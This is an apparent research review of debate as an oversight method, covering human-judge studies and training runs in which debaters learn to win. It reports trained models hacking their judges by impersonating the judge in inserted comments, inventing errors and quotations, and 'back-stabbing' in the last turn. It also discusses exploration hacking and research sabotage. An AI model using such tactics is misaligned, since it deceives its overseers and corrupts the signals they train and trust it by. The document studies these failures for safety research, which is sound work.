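The results are compatible because the earlier studies compared arguments with no arguments, while the later ones compared two opposing sides with a single side. Even if arguments add nothing to a good set of quotations, debate could still beat consultancy because a consultant has no opponent to quote the passages the consultant leaves out.

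Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where the earlier studies failed. Debates could always continue for another round, so debaters had to expect a challenge to anything they said. Judges could ask questions. And judges couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

Later evidence makes the first two less likely to be essential. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, and their debates still helped. Their human judges were equally accurate with and without asking questions. In the two-turn study, the same judges gave verdicts before and after reading the counter-arguments, and did no better the second time. With AI judges, Khan and colleagues found accuracy peaked after one or two rounds and didn't improve with more, up to six. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for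 one-turn and two-turn debates. But nobody varied the number of rounds for human judges who couldn't see the text.

The evidence that quotations help is better. In the single-turn study, judges who were given quotations were about 5 points more accurate than judges who were not. Khan and colleagues tested this only with AI judges, which also did worse without quotations.

Debater skill may also matter. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right more often with human debaters than with GPT-4 (84% against 78%), but the difference wasn't significant.

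None of the four studies gave the text to some judges and hid it from others to test the effect. I still think hiding the text is the most likely explanation for the change in results, because it determines how much the debaters can add. A judge who ignored the arguments in the single-turn study could still score over 70% from the story and quotations, whereas a judge who can't see the story and ignores the debaters can only guess. The judges also changed between studies, from online workers with 90 seconds per question to trained people with plenty of time, which could explain some of the difference.

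### When judges missed a sound objection

Michael and colleagues published a debate in which the judge overlooked a piece of evidence and the debater had a chance to point this out. The debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story, sells small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

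The first debater, defending the right answer, quoted a passage in which the police find "a cache of small arms" and the Cubans say that a Russian has framed them. The judge complained that this debater hadn't mentioned arms at all, and gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. When the debater replied that the quotation did mention them, the judge apologized and moved to 60% for the right answer. The debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car. The judge noticed that this happened after everything the opponent had quoted and that the opponent hadn't disputed it, and finished at 99% for the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer and the judge got it wrong.

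The researchers chose this example because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often replies prevent a wrong verdict. Their analysis of all the wrong verdicts is a better guide. They recorded every cause they could identify, so one verdict can appear in several categories. Debates between people produced about 24 wrong verdicts.

- In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, meaning the one defending the right answer.
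- In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a mistaken intuition that the judge already had.
- In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after the first round or immediately after switching sides.
- In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed.
- In 21%, a debater failed to respond to what the other side had said.

Judges did overlook sound objections, but honest debaters also often failed to make them. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round before deciding, both after the opening statements and after any change of mind, so that the other side can answer the argument that just persuaded the judge. The extra round wouldn't help a judge who reads the answer but misses its point. The researchers knew the right answers when they classified the errors, so an argument may have looked much clearer to them than it did to the judge.

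Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI debaters. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, inadequate replies to 26%, and judges misreading the debate or missing key evidence to 25%. Better debaters could therefore prevent many of these errors, although they might also cause new ones when arguing for the wrong answer.

Neither list has a category for judges who dismissed an objection because the debater had to make it. Judges in these experiments may not have had much reason to do so, since both debaters had assigned positions. A judge might be more tempted to dismiss a lone critic who attacks an answer someone freely chose.

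Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This can hurt the honest debater. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. Honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed a good tactic. In other cases, a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that an honest opponent had lied.

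### Hidden evidence or better refutation

Debate may have helped in these experiments mostly because it showed judges important passages of the source text, rather than because the arguments were good. In the lease example, a consultant who says the tenant can leave at any time won't quote clause 14, which forbids giving notice in the first year, but an opponent will. A judge who hasn't read the lease then learns about the decisive clause, even if neither side says anything clever about it.

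Several findings support this explanation. In the two studies with consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts with human consultants and 74% of those with AI consultants occurred partly because judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues in which judges could see everything, debate helped less and sometimes hurt.

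In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, and over a whole session they revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates. Judges did better in debate even though they saw less of the text. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the whole story can't refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations to support it. A critic is useful, for example, when a debater says that nothing in the story contradicts a claim. The judge can't check this directly, but can see whether the opponent quotes a passage that contradicts the claim.

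The reply shows that the amount of evidence doesn't explain the result, but the choice of evidence still could. A few lines chosen by two opponents can easily help a judge more than a page chosen by a consultant who is hiding something. To test whether the result comes from the choice of quotations or from the arguments, experimenters could hide the story from human judges, show every judge the quotations from both sides, and show the arguments to only half of them. The closest existing tests found no benefit from the arguments. They added nothing to the quotations in the single-turn study, where people could skim the story, and AI judges who couldn't see the story did best with quotations alone.

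Getting someone to reveal hidden evidence is still useful, for example when a critic has read code that the judge hasn't. Khan and colleagues warn that this works only if the judge can verify the evidence. In the physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, judges struggled to follow the argument even though they could read the whole question. Experiments in which judges couldn't read the story under debate give little reason to think that a quotation would have helped the physics judges.

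## What happens when answerer and critic are trained to win

In most of the debates described so far, the debaters were people or models that had not been trained to persuade that particular judge. Irving and colleagues proposed training copies of a model to debate each other, with every verdict changing how they argue next time. A judge who copes well with untrained debaters may not cope with debaters that have spent thousands of rounds learning what misleads the judge.

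### How a verdict becomes a reward

In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge gives a verdict on each. The training software then makes the answers that got better verdicts than average more likely in future. Its only information about which answers are right comes from the verdicts, so if the judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will learn to give more answers of that kind.

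The judge's average accuracy can hide this danger. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of those. Another 29.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge accepts 20% of them. The last 0.1% are wrong but contain a trick, such as a sentence claiming that an expert has checked the answer, and the judge accepts 95% of these. In an idealized model of training, the new probability of each kind of answer is proportional to

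$$P_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})\times e^{k\,r}$$

where $r$ is the reward (here, the acceptance rate) and $k$ grows as training continues. When $k$ is 10, 99% of the answers are right and the judge accepts 80% of them all. When $k$ is 50, answers with the trick make up 72% of the total, only 28% are right, and the judge accepts 91%. A developer who doesn't know the right answers sees only the acceptance rate, which keeps improving. This is judge hacking, a form of what researchers call *reward hacking*.

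A critic can make the trick less effective by pointing it out. If that lowers the acceptance rate for answers that use the trick from 95% to 50%, the model has no incentive to learn it. But the critic's reward comes from the same judge, so the critic will also learn tricks for persuading the judge.

### Debaters trained on stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters to win in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. A version of Claude 2 read a QuALITY story and wrote an argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. The reward for an argument was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. Later debaters beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the right answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But the judge wasn't clearly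 more accurate with stronger debaters, so the improvement seems to have come from training the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, was the first full test of self-play to find a gain from training the debaters. The debater, a small model called Llama 3 8B, argued for an assigned answer to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. The judge, which the researchers kept fixed, was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Ordinary GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant had been trained to persuade it.

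The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of people and GPT-4 debating. It then debated copies of itself. Whenever its turn came, it wrote two speeches instead of one, and the debate continued separately from each, so two turns gave four endings. The score of a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side over all the endings that followed from it. For each pair of speeches with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, training pushed the model to prefer the first with probability

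$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If one speech led to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the target was to prefer the first speech 80% of the time.

The trained debater won an average of 67% of its debates against versions of itself from different stages of training, compared with 31% for the starting model. It won 82.5% of its debates against the starting model. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points, although training did not reward the debaters for improving it. Similar training also made consultants more convincing. The judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

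The debaters' refutations of each other don't seem to have helped the judge. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant. When it rated a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the ratings, accuracy was 72%. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read both consultants together, and 77% in debate, where each side could also respond to the other. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from giving the judge a case for both answers. Either the refutations were poor or the judge made little use of them.

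Having an opponent may have helped more during training than in front of the judge. Debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches were repeated from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o judge. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had apparently learned what worked on one judge. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate training teaches a model to give better answers.

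### Paying the critic what the answerer loses

A team at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both answerer and critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team never updated. It voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The answerer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, $r$, and the critic's was $1-r$. If six of the eight votes favored the answerer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The answerer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. In the debates, the team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

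Without a critic, the answerer learned to hack the judge by impersonating the judge or a critic in comments inserted into its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Learning to please the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Training on only a fifth of the problems lowered rewards on unseen problems much more when the team trained with true answers than when it trained with the judge. The team suggests that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could worsen the answers to many others.

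To measure how well verdicts matched the truth, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{A_RR_W-A_WR_R}{\sqrt{(A_R+A_W)(A_R+R_R)(R_W+A_W)(R_W+R_R)}}$$

Here $A_R$ and $A_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted, and $R_R$ and $R_W$ are the numbers it rejected. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

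The answerer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. In a comparison run that used the true answers as the reward, it peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The team cares more that accuracy then stayed near its peak with debate but declined without a critic, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

These figures combine three runs without a critic and four with one, and only one run used true answers. The analysis also treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the 2-point difference look more certain than it is. Debate also trained the answerer more slowly, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the answerer. This may explain some of the delay in judge hacking, but probably not all of it, because accuracy with debate reached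 a higher peak, leveled off about 40% of the way through training and didn't collapse afterwards. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would be a better comparison.

### Instructions against rewards

The team tried two instructions for the critic. The first called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the outcome. The second told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it found no error, to point the judge to the part most worth checking without calling the solution correct. After training, critics behaved the same way under either instruction. They had often conceded early on but rarely did so later, since a reward of $1-r$ always favors objecting.

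Some of the trained critic's objections were useful, such as those pointing out steps the answerer had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won most of the votes, but a quibble that wins one vote in eight still earns the critic a reward of 0.125, whereas a concession that convinces the judge earns nothing.

Training also overrode instructions to cheat, but only when cheating lost votes. The team told the answerer to give wrong answers, and at first it did, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." It then learned to ignore the instruction, probably because right answers were easier to defend. But when the team told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept believing them. The answerer's accuracy still improved about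 as much.

### The stubborn judge

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, so the team tested whether the critic could do better. They trained it separately on solutions from a fixed answerer, this time using the true answers. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The team suggests that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too "stubborn" to change its first assessment, in which case a critic can find and explain an error and still lose.

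Part of the cause may be that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. A faulty step doesn't settle that, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself, and a weak judge often can't. If the judge had to decide whether the reasoning was sound instead, the faulty step would be enough to settle it.

### What a word limit costs

In early runs, the team set no limit on the critic's length. Its objections grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored long texts. An answerer can't learn from votes it loses whatever it writes. The team fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. Training went similarly with all three limits, but at 150 words the critic already used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

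The team thinks that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. In these experiments, the team could use the correct answers to confirm that the restriction had worked. A developer without the correct answers would notice a critic that wins 95% of the time, but couldn't easily tell whether a critic that wins 40% of the time is winning against the incorrect answers.

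A word limit also excludes some sound objections. "At n = 40, the formula gives 41 × 41" fits easily, but explaining a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words, because the critic may have to say what a step assumes, why the assumption fails and how this changes the answer. The original solution has no such limit, so the answerer benefits from making errors that take a long time to explain. The team hopes stronger judges or better protocols will make longer objections safe. An untested alternative is to exempt quotations and calculations that software has verified, so that the limit applies only to what the judge must take on trust.

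### Critics that condemn everything

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that did learn to overwhelm its judge. The answerer and critic were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it inadequate.

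In a longer format, the answerer could reply to the critic, who then spoke again. The critic learned to first say the solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the answerer could no longer respond. The researchers call this a "back-stab". After the first 50 training steps in this format, the weak judge rejected right answers much more often. The same thing happened more slowly when the Qwen model itself was the judge.

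Yet the answerer's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic, though not as well as training with true answers. This can happen because the software compares the answerer's attempts at the same problem, so harsh criticism of all of them matters less than whether the right ones still do better. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. A right answer is still five times as likely to be rewarded, so the answerer gradually learns to give more of them. Learning is inefficient, though, because with eight attempts, half of them right, there is a 61% chance that none is rewarded and the software learns nothing from that problem. The verdicts would also be almost useless to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer.

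The results come from one run of each protocol, and the researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. They attribute the spurious objections mainly to the rules. These always reward the critic for a rejection, never reward it for honesty, and give it the last word. The researchers suggest penalizing the critic heavily if the answerer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

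### Whether the critic needs training

An untrained critic may already provide most of the benefit, according to Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization*. Gould and colleagues at this research group imitated training without changing the models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 objections to each answer and 20 replies to each objection. A weaker Qwen model judged the exchanges. To imitate a trained answerer, the researchers drew several answers and kept the one the judge liked best. To imitate a trained critic, they kept the objection that did the most damage. If the judge's ranking of $N$ answers runs from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, the chance that the best of $n$ draws is answer $i$ is

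$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 answers and 10 draws, the judge's favorite comes up 18% of the time instead of 2%.

On programming problems without a critic, choosing the answers the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but choosing its most damaging objections made no measurable difference to accuracy on programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. But the main experiment covered only 28 questions, and the researchers call their results on the critic inconclusive. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary objections helped much more than picking the most damaging one, except on programming problems when the answerer could reply.

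Picking stronger objections helped on five of the ten programming problems, because they more often contained a working counterexample. In one problem, the program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M. The answerer had guessed a formula. In a weak objection, the critic tried N = 2 and M = 1, miscalculated, and concluded that the formula's result of 6 was correct. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger objection, the critic tried the same case and said the correct value was 4, which lowered the judge's estimate to 0.

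The formula is wrong, but so is the objection. This star has a center and two endpoints, and the first move always reaches one endpoint. From there, every two moves have an even chance of ending at the other endpoint, so reaching it takes four more moves on average, and the correct value is 5. The judge, which could only answer yes or no without reasoning first, gave the right verdict for a wrong reason. A developer who rewards objections like this one teaches the critic to name failing inputs confidently, whether or not it has worked them out correctly.

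### Why the results differ

| | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the debaters improved | Training | Training | Choosing among samples |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Programs, puzzles, proofs |
| Limit on the critic | 50–150 words | 768 tokens per text | One to three paragraphs |
| Last word | Critic, or answerer in a longer format | Critic | Critic, or answerer in a longer format |
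| Effect of having a critic | Accuracy slightly higher and stable for longer | Higher accuracy with a weak judge | Higher accuracy overall |
| Effect of improving the critic | Untrained critics no better than none in early tests | Many spurious objections | No measurable gain |

The results of the two training experiments are more consistent than they look. Both critics learned to object to almost everything, and the DeepMind critic also dominated when it could write at length. The DeepMind team adds that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. When most answers are right, a critic has fewer real errors to find but is still rewarded for finding something. Having the last word can't explain the difference by itself, because the DeepMind critic usually had it too.

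The disagreement about untrained critics is harder to explain. The DeepMind team concluded from preliminary runs that the critic has to train alongside the answerer, while Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was just as good. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 samples is much weaker than a full training run. It finds only what the model would occasionally write anyway, and can't produce a trick that works on every problem, like the impersonation in the DeepMind experiment. A fixed critic may be enough until the answerer has learned to get around it. The Arcadia critics also had to object without private reasoning, so even their best objections may have been poor.

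### Why replies may matter more in training

In the test-time experiments by Elasky and colleagues, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In training, the answerer's reply also affects which objections the critic learns to make. Suppose a judge upholds 70% of sound objections and 60% of bluffs when the answerer can't reply, but 60% and 20% when it can. An untrained critic objects only to wrong answers, while a trained one objects to every answer and has to bluff when the answer is right.

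| Critic and format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reply | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| Untrained, with reply | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| Trained, no reply | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Trained, with reply | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

In this invented case, an experimenter who tested only the untrained critic would conclude that replies do harm. But once the critic had learned to bluff, the answerer would learn much more from verdicts with replies than from verdicts without them.

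The DeepMind experiment with a weakened judge fits this explanation. The team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations and falsely claimed that the answerer had misread the problem. Verdicts stayed most reliable when the answerer could reply to the critic, less reliable with only a critic, and least reliable with no critic. With the normal judge, replies brought no advantage. The answerer also argued poorly in its replies, resorting to capital letters and accusations.

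An answerer's reply helps less if the critic can respond with a new accusation, as in the longer format used by Wells and colleagues. An answerer with the last word can also mislead the judge. Arcadia Alignment found that, on formal proofs, replies made the judge accept more answers and lowered the accuracy of the answers chosen.

### What a safety argument would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training for safety. A *safety case* is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where people use it. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and sends back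 something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

The argument has four steps: training brings both debaters close to their best possible play; an agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training during use keeps that fraction small; and the setting can tolerate that many errors. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

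On the first step, the DeepMind team tested answerers and critics against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly still improving. But that doesn't show they were playing as well as possible, and the separate training with true answers suggests the critic could judge solutions better than its debating showed. A model might avoid a winning strategy on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee against this, and say nobody knows how to provide one. One of their ideas is to keep training the critic against a fixed answerer. If the answerer's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence it wasn't holding back. The DeepMind tests with instructions to cheat provide little evidence about exploration hacking, because a model following such an instruction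 isn't necessarily trying to resist training.

The second step assumes that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reward right answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in debates. The most relevant evidence comes from the two training experiments on mathematics. In the longer format used by Wells and colleagues, training changed the debates until the weak judge performed much worse than at the start. The DeepMind judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one, but the team had to cap the critic's length to stop it from winning almost every debate. A developer would therefore have to test the judge on debates from late in training. All the judges in these experiments were AI models, so we don't know how quickly trained debaters would find the weaknesses of human judges.

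This step also assumes that answerers can't win with obfuscated arguments. To support that assumption, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which requires stable arguments. The experiments on mathematics used simpler protocols, so they don't test the assumption. Guan and Hou did train language models with prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still describe the outcome in their subtitle as "incentive misalignment".

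The DeepMind result is more encouraging for the third step. An answerer can't safely keep training while people use it if its accuracy peaks and then collapses, and debate prevented that collapse for the length of the experiment. But the experiment used the same kind of problem throughout, whereas a research agent would keep meeting new kinds.

The fourth step depends on how much damage the agent can do before the developers correct it. If one bad decision does at most $D$ damage and the developers retrain the agent after every $k$ decisions, then $D\times k$ must be small compared with what is at stake. The answerer in the DeepMind experiment still got about a quarter of the problems wrong. That error rate might be tolerable if each error wastes an afternoon of research, but not if a single false result could lead the company to release a dangerous system.
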